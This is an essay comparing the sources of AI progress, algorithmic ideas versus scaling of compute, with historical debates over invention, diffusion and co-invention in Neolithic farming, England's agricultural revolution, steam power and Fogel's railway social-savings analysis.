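# New ideas, scale and application in AI progress, compared with earlier revolutions in computing and farming

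## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved rapidly since about 2012. Researchers disagree about whether this came from new methods or from computing power, which AI companies have bought in growing amounts and used on methods they already had. Economic historians have a similar and much older disagreement about whether crops, steam engines and office computers changed economies by themselves, or whether the change came from the long work of the farmers, mill owners and clerks who put them to use.

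Both disputes are about whether a large change came from a discovery or from doing more with what already existed. The answer affects what one should expect next, because discoveries are hard to schedule, whereas spending on computer chips or on retraining a workforce follows budgets that an outsider can at least estimate. But "more" in the AI dispute means more arithmetic used to make a single system, while in the historical dispute it means more users and the changes they make to their own work. An AI system could improve a great deal with extra arithmetic and still go unused in most offices, so answering one question does not settle the other.

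Economists already connect progress in AI with progress in other industries. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation to AI. It also cites evidence that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. This makes it hard to separate ideas from scale, since the supply of ideas seems to depend on how much people spend looking for them.

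### Training, compute and data

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions. Numbers go in, the function multiplies and adds them in many layers, and other numbers come out. The result depends on the network's parameters, which are adjustable values that can number in the billions or more. These values start out random, so the output is useless at first.

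Training replaces the random values with useful ones. To train a network on text, a program turns a passage into numbers, feeds them in, and reads off the probability that the network assigns to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). It then compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. The size of the error is called the loss. The program uses calculus to work out whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, and adjusts all the parameters a little accordingly. It then moves on to the next passage and repeats the process an enormous number of times.

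The data are the passages, images or recordings on which the network trains. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running a model, and its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication. For a standard text network, training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A network with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Doubling either the size of the network or the amount of text doubles the computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars in data, labour and computing.

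Developers usually train AI models in stages. The first stage, pretraining, is a long run over a very large body of data. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and reasoning, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer or that a computer verifies as correct.

### Scaling and algorithmic ideas

Scaling means improving a model by using more compute, more data or a larger network, without changing the method. An algorithmic idea changes the method, for example by arranging the layers differently or using a different rule to adjust the parameters. Training on ten times as much text of the same kind is scaling, but a better procedure for deciding which text to keep is an algorithmic idea. Letting a trained model do more computation before it answers involves both, because it uses more compute but first required a training method that makes the extra computation helpful.

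Cunningham and colleagues put ideas and compute on one scale by defining algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If an old method needs 100 units of compute to reach some test score and a new one needs 25, efficiency has quadrupled, and the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of four. This is catch-up progress, which means reaching an already achieved level with less compute. Frontier progress means raising the best performance anyone has achieved. A laboratory can make frontier progress by using the compute it saves to train a stronger model, but only if the new method keeps its advantage at the larger size.

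Whether it does so is a question about the shape of a line. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a straight line relates a model's capability, C, to the logarithm of its training compute, F:

C = k log F + b

Scaling moves a model along this line, while an algorithmic idea changes the line by raising either its intercept, b, or its slope, k. Suppose, for illustration, that b is zero and k is 10, with logarithms to base ten, so that each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. An idea that adds 5 points to b cuts the compute needed for any score by a factor of about 3.2, regardless of model size. An idea that instead raises k to 12.5 cuts compute by a larger factor at higher scores. A score of 50 then takes 10⁴ units of compute instead of 10⁵, a tenfold reduction, and a score of 100 takes 10⁸ instead of 10¹⁰, a hundredfold reduction.

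An idea of this kind, whose compute-equivalent gain grows as developers use more compute, is a scale-dependent improvement. Credit for the gain can't be divided neatly between the idea and the scale, because developers get the hundredfold saving only if they have the budget for the larger model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of measured algorithmic progress may therefore depend on growing budgets. Scaling laws, the formulas that predict how much a model gains from scaling, describe movement along the line and do not solve this problem.

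### Invention, diffusion and co-invention

In the historical question, an invention is the first working form of a new method or device. Diffusion is the spread of an existing method or device among its users. It is typically slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the last users adopt it.

A good deal of work lies between inventing a technology and putting it to use, and the inventor does little of it. In *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996) call this work co-invention. It includes the new procedures, skills and products that users must devise before a technology is useful to them. "Purely technical progress is rarely sufficient to make an invention economically important," they write. They study the move by large American organisations from mainframes, central machines that ran nearly every program, to networks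 in which desktop computers shared the work with servers. Prototypes existed by the late 1980s, and technologists forecast a fairly quick change, but it was slow. Each organisation had its own complicated programs and had built routines around them, and off-the-shelf software could do little to lower the cost of redesigning both.

Co-invention makes it hard to separate new ideas from application in the earlier revolutions, much as scale-dependent improvements make it hard to separate new ideas from scale in AI. A firm that reorganises its payroll around a new machine is developing ideas of its own, even if it never patents them. Counting all such work as "application" would understate how much discovery happens outside the laboratory.

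### General-purpose technologies

Some technologies set off co-invention almost everywhere. In *General Purpose Technologies* (1995), the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg called these general-purpose technologies and gave them three properties. They spread to most sectors of the economy. They keep improving, which keeps lowering costs for their users. They also make research more productive in the industries that use them, which prompts further inventions there. One of the economists' examples was the electric motor, which saved energy and also let engineers design more efficient factories.

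The further inventions matter because they can prolong growth. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast general-purpose technologies with the light bulb. Output per hour grows faster while an invention like the light bulb is spreading. Once the market is full, output per hour stays at its new, higher level, but the extra growth stops. A general-purpose technology raises growth for longer because users keep building new things on top of it.

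One worry about the term "general purpose technology" is that almost anything might qualify. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, looked at a list by Richard Lipsey and two co-authors that included the waterwheel, the factory system, mass production, lasers and the internet. They feared that the concept "may be getting out of hand", since history may be too short to hold so many separate revolutions, and suggested that some of the entries were branches of deeper breakthroughs.

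Alexander Field, an economic historian, criticised the category of general-purpose technologies in 2011. He pointed out that the cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seed, has one purpose but arguably had a large effect on productivity, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes but was only a marginal improvement on earlier pens. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, reply that a general-purpose technology must also have no close substitutes. This excludes the pen but not electricity, which has no close substitute for most of its present uses, such as running a computer. They concede that the category's boundaries are vague, since the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, but people can argue about when it became one.

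This answers the objection about the pen but not the one about the cotton gin, and Bekar and colleagues accept that narrow inventions can have some of the same effects as general ones. Their definition also covers the three-masted sailing ship, so the complaint about long lists still applies. It seems safest to use the label to describe how broadly a technology is used, without implying that its economic effect is large. Some economists include a lasting effect on the whole economy in the definition, but then they can't use the definition to test whether such technologies always have one. Bekar and colleagues leave the effect out for this reason. They give the example of lasers, which astronomers, shops and hospitals all use, but which fitted into the existing economy without much disruption.

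### What counts as a revolution

The word "revolution" has been used loosely in this field from the start. According to Coleman (1989), in *Myth, history and the Industrial Revolution*, French writers were speaking of a *révolution industrielle* by the 1820s and 1830s, by analogy with their political revolutions. Friedrich Engels made the phrase the name of a great historical event, and Arnold Toynbee's lectures, published in 1884 after his death, later popularized it in Britain. Scholars then identified industrial revolutions in periods from the Bronze Age to the twentieth century. The term "technological change" is hardly more precise. Godin (2015), in *Technological Change*, traces it to arguments about unemployment in the 1930s and finds both a narrow and a broad meaning.

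The answer depends partly on the measure used. In Britain's Industrial Revolution, which historians usually date from 1760 to 1830, national income grew gradually while patents and cotton output grew much faster. Mokyr argues in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution* that no test can decide which of these "measures" the event. He sorts historians into four schools, according to whether they put markets and social relations, the factory, national totals or technology first. Much of their disagreement seems less serious given that they are measuring different things.

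A claim of revolution can mean at least three things, and each calls for its own evidence:

- A break in method. The evidence is what the new device or procedure can do, and at what cost, next to the best earlier one.
- Rapid spread in use. Here one needs the share of potential users who have taken it up, and how fast that share rose.
- A change in output or ways of life, which shows in production, wages, the kind of work people do and where they live.

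Mokyr's technological school studies invention and diffusion together, but invention can happen without wide diffusion. A hydrogen fuel cell makes electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning the fuel to drive a generator, which is a clear break in method. Bekar and colleagues credit it with many of the traits that could make a technology general-purpose, but note that its efficiency had stayed too low for it to become pervasive. It therefore did not spread rapidly or transform output or daily life.

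Economists usually analyse changes in output using total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Its growth is the growth in output minus the growth in labour and capital, each weighted by its importance in production.

If output grows by 3 per cent in a year and the weighted inputs by 2 per cent, total factor productivity has grown by about 1 per cent. This remainder is the usual measure of technical progress in an economy, but it also reflects other influences. The Reed College teaching case *Information Technology and Productivity* mentions the weather and changes in environmental regulation.

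Estimates of algorithmic progress in AI use a similar subtraction. Researchers measure how much models have improved, subtract the improvement that extra compute would have brought under the old method, and credit the rest to better algorithms. Both remainders therefore include the effects of uncounted inputs, which look like progress. If a laboratory buys better data without disclosing it, its algorithms will seem to have improved. If a company spends years reorganising around a new machine and statisticians don't record that effort as investment, the eventual payoff will appear as an unexplained rise in productivity.

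## How farming began and how England's farms changed, to 1850

People in south-west Asia began to farm between about 12,000 and 11,000 years ago, and others later did so independently in China, Mexico and elsewhere. The archaeologist V. Gordon Childe called the change the Neolithic Revolution, after the Neolithic, or New Stone Age. According to *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe* (Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman, 2005), he thought that farming made populations grow until they ran short of land, and that migrants looking for more brought the first crops and livestock to Europe. Most archaeologists now think the change took thousands of years, although Childe's name for it suggests something sudden.

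### How long domestication took

In *Convergent evolution and parallelism in plant domestication*, Fuller, Denham and colleagues (2014) distinguish cultivation, in which people manage soil and plants, from domestication, in which the plants themselves change. In cereals the main change is in how the plant drops its seed. A ripe ear of wild wheat or barley shatters, or breaks apart and scatters its grain. A rare mutant whose ear stays whole does badly in the wild. But people who harvest ripe plants lose less of the mutant's grain, so if they sow part of the harvest, the next crop will contain slightly more mutants. Eventually almost every plant holds its grain until someone threshes it, and the crop depends on farmers to reproduce.

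Archaeologists can follow this change in charred fragments of ears. An ear that shatters by itself leaves a smooth scar at each break, while threshing tears a non-shattering ear and leaves a rough one. Researchers count both kinds at sites of known age to track the rising share of rough scars. According to Bower's *Early farmers took time to tame wheat*, Ken-ichi Tanno and George Willcox examined 804 fragments from four ancient villages in Turkey and Syria for *How fast was wild wheat domesticated?* (2006). Non-shattering wheat appeared about 9,500 years ago, but shattering wheat was still common in the fields 2,000 years later. Fuller and colleagues estimate that the change took 2,000 to 2,500 years or more in the Old World cereals they compared.

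Researchers had once expected it to take 20 to 200 years, because they thought that harvesting with sickles would strongly favour the mutants. Allaby, Stevens and colleagues (2017), in *Geographic mosaics and changing rates of cereal domestication*, estimated how strong the advantage really was. They express it as a selection coefficient, s, which is roughly the mutants' proportional gain over other plants in each generation. In a simplified version of the calculation, with one generation a year, the ratio of mutants to other plants grows like compound interest:

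ratio after n years = starting ratio × (1 + s)ⁿ

To go from 1 per cent of the crop to 99 per cent, the mutants must raise their ratio to the other plants about 9,800-fold. With an advantage of 10 per cent a year that takes 96 years, but with 0.3 per cent it takes about 3,070. For Chinese rice, Allaby and colleagues estimate an advantage of around 0.1 per cent at first and a little over 0.3 per cent during the fastest period. In wheat and barley, selection was strongest between 8500 and 7500 BC. Allaby's team suggest that early farmers weakened selection by leaving fields fallow, varying how they harvested and topping up their stores with wild grain.

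Peleg, Abbo and Gopher (2022), in *When half is more than the whole*, dispute this way of dating domestication. Wheat has two copies of the main gene controlling shattering, and if only one is mutated, the ear shatters at the top and holds at the bottom. A single ear can therefore leave both kinds of scar. The mix also depends on when people harvested, because the brittle upper part has fallen by late in the season. Peleg and colleagues conclude that the scars can't support the slow account over the rival one, in which people domesticated crops quickly and on purpose.

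This is a good reason to distrust precise percentages for wheat. It matters less for barley, where one mutation is enough to hold the ear together, and barley also changed slowly. Harvest dates could distort the count for any cereal, but they would have had to shift in the same direction for many centuries to produce the trend by themselves, so slow change still seems more likely.

Grain size is less reliable evidence. Fuller and colleagues report that the seeds of most seed crops grew 20 to 60 per cent larger in one or two dimensions, perhaps because large seeds come up better from the deep soil of a tilled field. Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication*, tested this at two early villages in Jordan. At one of them, el-Hemmeh, barley grains averaged 2.40 mm across before 8700 BC, when the ears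 still shattered, and 2.47 mm after 7500 BC, when most ears no longer did. The grains had therefore hardly grown while the crop was becoming domesticated. Carbon isotopes in the grains, which show how much water a plant had, indicated that larger grains tended to come from wetter ground. Water accounted for only about a quarter of the variation at el-Hemmeh, but the weeds among the early grain were kinds that grow on untilled land. Some large grains that archaeologists took for signs of cultivation may have come from plants that had more water.

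Domesticating crops didn't immediately produce a farming society either. Fuller and colleagues note that people in eastern North America had domesticated several seed crops by about 4,000 years ago, but kept relying more on wild nuts than on these crops for another 2,000 years. In northern China, farmers began clearing forest on a large scale only millennia after domesticated millet became widespread.

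### How farming spread across Europe

Pinhasi and colleagues collected radiocarbon dates from 735 early farming sites in Europe and the Near East. They estimated how fast farming spread by fitting a straight line to the sites' ages and their distances from several possible starting points. Farming advanced by 0.6 to 1.3 km a year, without speeding up or slowing down overall. It took more than 3,000 years, or about 100 generations, to reach north-west Europe.

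The farmers themselves may have moved (demic diffusion), or foragers may have copied their neighbours (cultural diffusion). Pinhasi and colleagues compared the measured speed with a model in which only farmers move:

v = √(am/T) / (1 + aT/2)

Here v is the speed, a is the yearly growth rate of the farming population, T is the length of a generation, and m is the average squared distance that people move in a generation. The denominator allows for children staying with their parents until they grow up. With growth of about 3.2 per cent a year, generations of 32 years and an m of 1,500 square kilometres, the front advances by about 0.8 km a year. The full range of plausible values gives speeds of 0.6 to 1.1 km a year, which fits the archaeological record well.

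But a good fit doesn't show that no foragers learned to farm. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, simulated the spread with different amounts of learning and found that, within realistic limits, learning hardly changed the speed. Ancient DNA is more useful, because foragers who took up farming would have passed on forager ancestry to later farmers. LaPolice and colleagues fitted their model to the ancestry of 618 Neolithic Europeans and concluded that fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a forager to farming in a given year. Early farmers in Spain, at the far end of the continent, still had over 95 per cent Anatolian ancestry, according to studies cited in *A three-population wave-of-advance model for the European early Neolithic*.

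The farmers and hunter-gatherers did mix, though mostly later. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, compared simulations with 67 ancient genomes from the route through the Balkans and central Europe. In the scenario that fitted best, mixing increased in each place after farmers arrived. Long journeys, about 2 per cent of all moves, also helped to explain how quickly farming spread.

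Elsewhere, foragers took up farming themselves. In central Anatolia, *Late Pleistocene human genome suggests a local origin for the first farmers* reports 80 to 90 per cent genetic continuity between foragers and the farmers who followed them. Around the Baltic, the shift to farming was gradual and involved little or no ancestry from incoming farmers, according to earlier work cited in *Paleogenomic Evidence for Multi-generational Mixing between Neolithic Farmers and Mesolithic Hunter-Gatherers*.

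In most of Europe, farming spread mainly because farmers had many children, some of whom cleared land further on. A graph of the share of Europeans who farmed would look like the adoption curve of a popular machine, but most of the rise would come from farmers growing in number while foragers declined, since few people switched between foraging and farming.

### More people, often in worse health

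Early farmers' skeletons suggest that farming was hard on the body. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review that found falling height in 14 analyses from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, measured 407 adult skeletons from central and south-east Europe and found impaired growth followed by about 6,000 years of gradual recovery. In some regions, however, height held steady or rose. The usual explanation for the decline, which *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* summarises, is that early farmers ate a narrower diet, faced a greater risk of famine, and caught more infections because they lived in permanent settlements.

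Yet the population grew much larger after farming began. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* sets out a theory that starchy food and settled life allowed women to have more children, and that populations at first grew by 1 to 2 per cent a year. In this theory, deaths, especially of infants, then rose until they matched births and growth stopped. Part of the evidence is that cemeteries contain a larger share of young people after farming begins, as a high birth rate would produce. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* warns that these cemetery samples are often small and hard to date. Even so, they helped to refute the older idea that population growth came first and forced people to farm.

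Population growth explains how farming could transform society while many people lived worse. Farming spread because more children survived, which can happen even as diet and health get worse. A village of 100 people that grows by 1 per cent a year has about 730 after two centuries, even if they are all shorter than foragers. Neighbours whose numbers stay level soon become a minority. The villagers also can't easily go back to foraging, because the wild food nearby would no longer feed them all.

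Height is an imperfect measure of welfare, though. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* suggests that early Mediterranean farmers may have been short partly because their bodies put energy into having children at the expense of growth. If so, the higher birth rate helped make them short, along with hunger and disease.

Of the three senses of "revolution", the Neolithic case clearly fits the one about output and ways of life, since farming eventually supported towns and far larger populations. It fits the one about method only over a very long period, because crops that can't survive without people were new but emerged too slowly for anyone to have noticed. It fits the one about rapid spread only in some districts, which changed quickly once farmers arrived, and not across the continent as a whole.

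### When was England's agricultural revolution?

Historians argue about when English farming became more productive. Overton describes the traditional story, in which a few heroic individuals brought about selective breeding, new crops such as turnips and clover, and enclosure. Enclosure ended common rights to land and replaced shared open fields with private holdings.

Later historians looked for the agricultural revolution in quite different periods. The main accounts are Eric Kerridge's *The Agricultural Revolution* (1967), J. D. Chambers and Gordon Mingay's *The Agricultural Revolution 1750–1880* (1966), Mark Overton's *Agricultural Revolution in England* (1996) and Robert Allen's *Tracking the Agricultural Revolution in England* (1999).

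| Historian | Dates | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Kerridge | 1560–1767 | Farmers alternated fields between grass and crops, and flooded meadows to get early grass |
| Chambers and Mingay | 1750–1880 | Enclosure and new farming methods |
| Overton | 1750–1850 | Farmers grew fodder crops on a large scale |
| Allen | 1600–1750 | Small farmers in open fields raised their yields |

Overton bases his case on the growth in farm output. Mingay (1996), who took part in the dispute himself, summarises the figures for 1700 to 1850 in a review of Overton's book. Output rose by 170 to 180 per cent while the farmed area grew by a third, so each acre produced about twice as much. Cereal yields rose two and a half times, and output per worker roughly doubled, or grew by just under half a per cent a year. Most of the gain per acre came after 1800. Overton rejects Kerridge's earlier date, arguing that farmers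 who ploughed up old pasture may have been using up its stored nitrogen in a desperate attempt to grow more grain.

Allen used three other indicators, and all pointed to 1600–1750. One was how much food people would have bought at the prices and incomes of the time. Another was crop yields, which he worked out from probate inventories, the lists of a dead person's possessions that neighbours usually drew up for the probate court. The third was rent adjusted for inflation, since tenants will pay more for land as it becomes more productive. If he is right, the main improvement came before the enclosures by Act of Parliament in the later eighteenth century, so they can't have caused it.

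Some of the disagreement comes from how historians estimate output. Nobody recorded the national harvest, so one method multiplies the population by a fixed amount of food per person and adjusts for trade. This gives little or no growth from the mid-seventeenth century until well into the eighteenth. A method that lets consumption vary with prices and wages gives growth of as much as 43 per cent between 1700 and 1760. Mingay also argues, against Overton, that the market for food was already large in 1700, so it would be odd for farmers to have waited another fifty or a hundred years to respond.

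E. A. Wrigley's population figures, which Overton reprints, offer a rough check. The share of people living outside farming was under 25 per cent in 1520, about 45 per cent in 1700 and nearly 64 per cent in 1801. If people ate about the same amount throughout and trade in food was small, each person in a farming household fed about 1.3 people in 1520, 1.8 in 1700 and 2.8 in 1801. That number grew by about 0.2 per cent a year before 1700 and 0.4 per cent a year after. Productivity was rising well before Overton's revolution, as Kerridge and Allen would expect, but it rose faster in the eighteenth century. All the estimates are indirect, so I would not put much weight on any single set of dates. A long rise that sped up after 1700 fits the evidence better than a revolution with a clear beginning and end.

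### From first use to common use

The four-course rotation was a good method, but it spread slowly. Farmers had traditionally left part of their land unsown each year to let it recover. Under the new rotation they sowed all their land every year, growing wheat, turnips, barley and clover in turn. Bacteria in clover roots take nitrogen from the air and enrich the soil. Turnips feed livestock through the winter, and the animals' manure goes back on the fields.

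A farm that follows this rotation exactly has half its land in turnips and clover. In Norfolk, the county most famous for it, the two crops together took up 9 per cent of the sown area in 1660–1739 and 49 per cent by 1836, according to research cited by Mingay. So Norfolk farmers as a group came close to the full rotation only about 170 years after some of them began growing the crops. Overton suggests that the first growers mainly wanted a secure supply of fodder, and that higher grain yields were an unintended result. Much of the value of turnips and clover thus came from a use farmers discovered later, which is a kind of co-invention.

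The seed drill also spread slowly. Jethro Tull built his horse-drawn drill in about 1701 and described his system in a book thirty years later. The drill dropped seed in straight rows at an even depth, so a horse could pull a hoe between them to kill weeds. But early drills were expensive and hard to keep working, and most English farmers continued to scatter seed by hand into the nineteenth century.

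According to Mingay's summary, output per worker rose before 1850 because horses took over work from people, farms became larger and hand tools improved. Machines explain little of this rise, since they became important only from the middle of the nineteenth century. The Economics Observatory reports that by the late 1870s machines harvested two-thirds of cereal crops and steam powered three-quarters of threshing.

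English farming therefore meets the test of changed output, although the change took 150 years or more, but it fails the test of rapid spread. Whether there was a break in method is harder to judge. Tull's drill was a clear departure from sowing by hand, but it raised output little while so few farmers used it. Turnips and clover raised output far more, but English farmers were already familiar with both by 1750.

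## Steam, railways and the first tests of a claimed revolution

Steam engines, cotton mills and railways changed Britain so visibly that few historians at first tried to measure their economic effects. From the 1960s, economic historians began to estimate how much a particular machine had added to growth, and how much poorer a country would have been without it. The estimates were often surprisingly small. Historians still disagree about whether the machines mattered less than people had thought or whether the methods leave too much out.

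### How fast Britain grew

Growth accounting is the subtraction that economists use to find the growth of total factor productivity:

ΔA/A = ΔY/Y − c × ΔK/K − w × ΔL/L

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is total factor productivity. Each fraction is a yearly growth rate. The weights c and w are the shares of national income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. Economists use income shares as weights because, in a competitive market, owners and workers should earn roughly what their capital and labour add to output.

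*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) gives growth accounts for Britain that weight capital at 0.4 and labour at 0.6. Between 1780 and 1831, the classic decades of the Industrial Revolution, output grew by 1.7 per cent a year. Capital grew by 1.5 per cent a year, which explains 0.6 percentage points of that growth, and labour grew by about 1.3 per cent, which explains another 0.8. That leaves 0.3 points a year for all improvements in technology and organisation combined.

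Historians had expected much more. In 1981 Charles Feinstein estimated that total factor productivity growth jumped from 0.2 per cent a year before 1800 to 1.3 per cent in 1800–30, then fell to 0.8 per cent. The later figures show no jump, with growth rising from zero in 1760–80 to 0.3 per cent in 1780–1831 and 0.75 per cent in 1831–73.

The lower figures came from Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley, who in the 1980s recalculated how fast British output had grown. Much of their case was that earlier indexes had given too much weight to cotton, whose output grew spectacularly. For example, if cotton grew by 8 per cent a year and everything else by 1 per cent, total output would grow by 1.7 per cent with cotton at 10 per cent of the economy, but by only 1.2 per cent with cotton at 3 per cent.

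Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson replied in 1992, in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution*, that slow average growth can hide radical change in particular industries and regions. The cotton example also supports them, because an industry that grows by 8 per cent a year doubles in nine years, however little it adds to the national total. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, makes the related point that he thinks the nineteenth century was remarkable less for its growth than for the shift in what people did for a living.

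Berg and Hudson's reply shows that the lower estimates measure something else, not that they are wrong. The revision removed the sudden leap in productivity around 1800 but left a large acceleration in output growth, from 0.6 per cent a year in 1760–80 to 2.4 per cent in 1831–73.

### What steam added

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. To estimate its effect, Crafts adds two contributions to output per worker. One comes from capital deepening, meaning that each worker has more steam power. It equals the growth of steam power per worker multiplied by steam engines' share of national income. The other comes from better engines, which deliver the same power at a lower cost and so free resources for other uses.

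For factory and mine engines in 1870–1910, the calculation goes as follows:

- Steam power per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year, and the engines earned 2.2 per cent of national income. Multiplying the two gives about 0.09 per cent a year.
- The yearly cost of one horsepower, in the prices of 1900, fell from £7.9 to £4.0. British firms had 9.659 million horsepower by the end of the period, so they saved about £37.7 million, or 1.84 per cent of national output. Spread over 40 years, that is about 0.05 per cent a year.

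Together these engines added about 0.14 per cent a year. For 1760–1800 the same method gives only 0.01 per cent, because income from the engines was only 0.1 per cent of national income. Steam raised British workers' productivity by less than half a per cent in total over those four decades.

Crafts repeats the exercise for railways and steamships. The figures are percentage points added each year to the growth of output per worker:

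| Period | Engines in mines and factories | Railways | Steamships | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam's contribution to growth peaked in 1850–70, about 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent. Electricity made its main contribution to American growth about 40 years after the first commercial power stations. Crafts's accounts imply that output per worker grew by about 1.15 per cent a year in 1831–73, so steam supplied roughly a third of the growth even in its peak decades.

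Prices suggest that mill owners had good reason for the long delay in adopting steam. Steam power in a Manchester mill cost about £20 per horsepower a year in both 1800 and 1830, and many mills could get enough power from a river. Steam did not catch up with water as a source of power until 1830, when each supplied about 165,000 horsepower. By 1870 steam supplied about nine times as much as water.

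Engineers made the steam engine much more efficient. Engines before Watt's burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour. Watt's burned 12.5, the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century burned 5, and the best engines of the early twentieth century burned 2. Engineers in Cornwall had used high pressure in tin mines early in the nineteenth century because coal was expensive there. Lancashire had cheap coal and its mills needed very reliable power, so high pressure didn't pay there until engineers developed a better boiler in the early 1840s.

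The same pattern is even clearer in shipping. A steamship crossed the Atlantic under continuous steam in 1838, but early steamships had to carry so much coal that it took up space needed for cargo. In 1870 a steam voyage of more than about 3,500 miles was still unprofitable. By the 1890s, after further savings in coal and a fall in the price of steel, steamships could sail profitably from Britain to California.

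Much of the delay therefore came from waiting for further inventions, although it looks like slow diffusion if one counts from 1769. Watt's engine began a long series of improvements, and most of the economic gain came from the later ones. Co-invention by users, which slowed the move from mainframes to networks, seems to have mattered less for steam than the cost of the engine.

The calculation leaves out spillovers, the improvements that steam made possible elsewhere in the economy. Crafts cites research that found hardly any before 1850. The main inventions in textiles, for instance, first ran on other kinds of power. Spillovers may have been larger later. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg, in *A General Purpose Technology at Work*, study the Corliss engine, an efficient design with a very even flow of power, which first reached Britain in 1861. Water power had confined factories to places with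 the right landscape and climate. Engines like the Corliss let manufacturers build close to one another in cities, which may have made them more productive. Counting these gains would raise the figures for steam, but mostly those after 1850, so the peak would still come late.

Growth accounting can also overstate a technology's contribution. If nobody had built steam engines, investors would have put their money into something else, which would also have raised output. The American economist Robert Fogel therefore wanted to count only the savings from better technology and leave out capital deepening. By that measure, steam's contribution in 1850–70 falls by about half, to 0.21 per cent a year.

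### America without railways

Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, argued that the shift in freight from boats to railroads was very weak evidence of the railroads' value. Other writers had called the railroad decisive for the country's growth. Boats on the Mississippi carried six times as much freight as the railroads in the early 1850s, and by 1889 the railroads carried five times as much as the boats. But a small saving can cause a shift like this. If a Chicago merchant earns nine cents of profit on each bushel of wheat, and the railroad can deliver it for two cents less than a boat, rail raises his profit by 22 per cent, so he and every other merchant will switch. Yet if all the wheat that went east in 1890 had moved from boat to train for those two cents, the country would have saved only $3.3 million.

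A new technology can take over a market completely by being slightly better than the old one, so rapid spread alone does not show that it is revolutionary.

Fogel proposed to measure what he called the social saving: the extra cost of moving the same goods between the same places without railroads. Leunig writes it as

social saving = (old price − new price) × quantity moved with the new technology

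The result depends heavily on what one takes to be the old technology. Fogel began with horse-drawn wagons. In 1890 about 12.7 million tons of corn and wheat travelled from the Midwest to the East and South, over an average distance that he put at 900 miles. Wagons cost about 25 cents per ton-mile and trains less than one cent, so he rounded the difference to 25 cents:

12.7 million tons × 900 miles × $0.25 ≈ $2.86 billion

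Adding livestock and the upkeep of roads would bring the figure to about $4 billion, more than a third of everything the United States produced that year. If wagons had been the only alternative, the railroad would have been indispensable.

But farmers could also ship by water. All the Midwestern cities that collected grain for shipment lay on navigable lakes or rivers, and so did most of the cities that received it. Boat rates between Chicago and New York were only about a quarter of rail rates per ton-mile. However, boats took longer routes, lost more cargo and stopped for about five months of the year, so the railroad was still cheaper overall in most cases. After allowing for these costs, Fogel found that the railroad's social saving on this long-distance farm trade was about 1 per cent of national income.

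Fogel's book *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964) extended the estimate to short journeys and other goods. According to Leunig, the total benefit from rail freight came to at most 4.7 per cent of national output in 1890. For one version of his estimate for farm goods, Fogel planned 5,000 miles of canals that Americans might have dug without railways, and used detailed maps to check that the gradients would have allowed them. Most of the benefit came from short lines into districts that otherwise had only wagons. On the trunk routes, which carried most of the traffic, canals were already a decent substitute.

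Critics have attacked the method from both directions. Some think it exaggerates the benefit, because it assumes that people would have bought as much transport at the old, higher price. If total spending stays the same when the price changes, a common assumption about demand, halving the price gives people a benefit worth only 69 per cent of the social saving. The gap widens when prices fall further. For passenger railways in England and Wales in 1865, the social saving would be about 4.5 times the true benefit if fares fell to an eighth of their old level and demand responded a little more strongly than this assumption implies. Fogel later accepted this criticism, but it strengthened his case that railroads were not indispensable, because even an overestimate of the saving came out small.

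The formula's omissions are a more serious problem for Fogel. The economist Paul David argued in 1969 that cheap transport lets other industries grow, and that some industries get cheaper as they grow. He thought the full benefit might be ten times the social saving, although he gave no examples. Leunig gives the example of Sears, a mail-order company with a 786-page catalogue in 1897, which could buy and ship on that scale only because railways reached its customers. Firms may also gain from being near each other, and railways let them cluster while selling to distant buyers. A study of Britain in 1911 found that this effect was small because canals had already made such clustering possible, which is much the same reason that Fogel's estimate was small.

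Using prices to measure the gain from railways also has problems. If a railway cuts its fares without cutting its costs, passengers gain what shareholders lose, and society as a whole is no better off. Nobody knows what canals would have charged in 1890 if they had carried all the traffic. More traffic might have caused congestion, or it might have paid for larger boats and so lowered rates.

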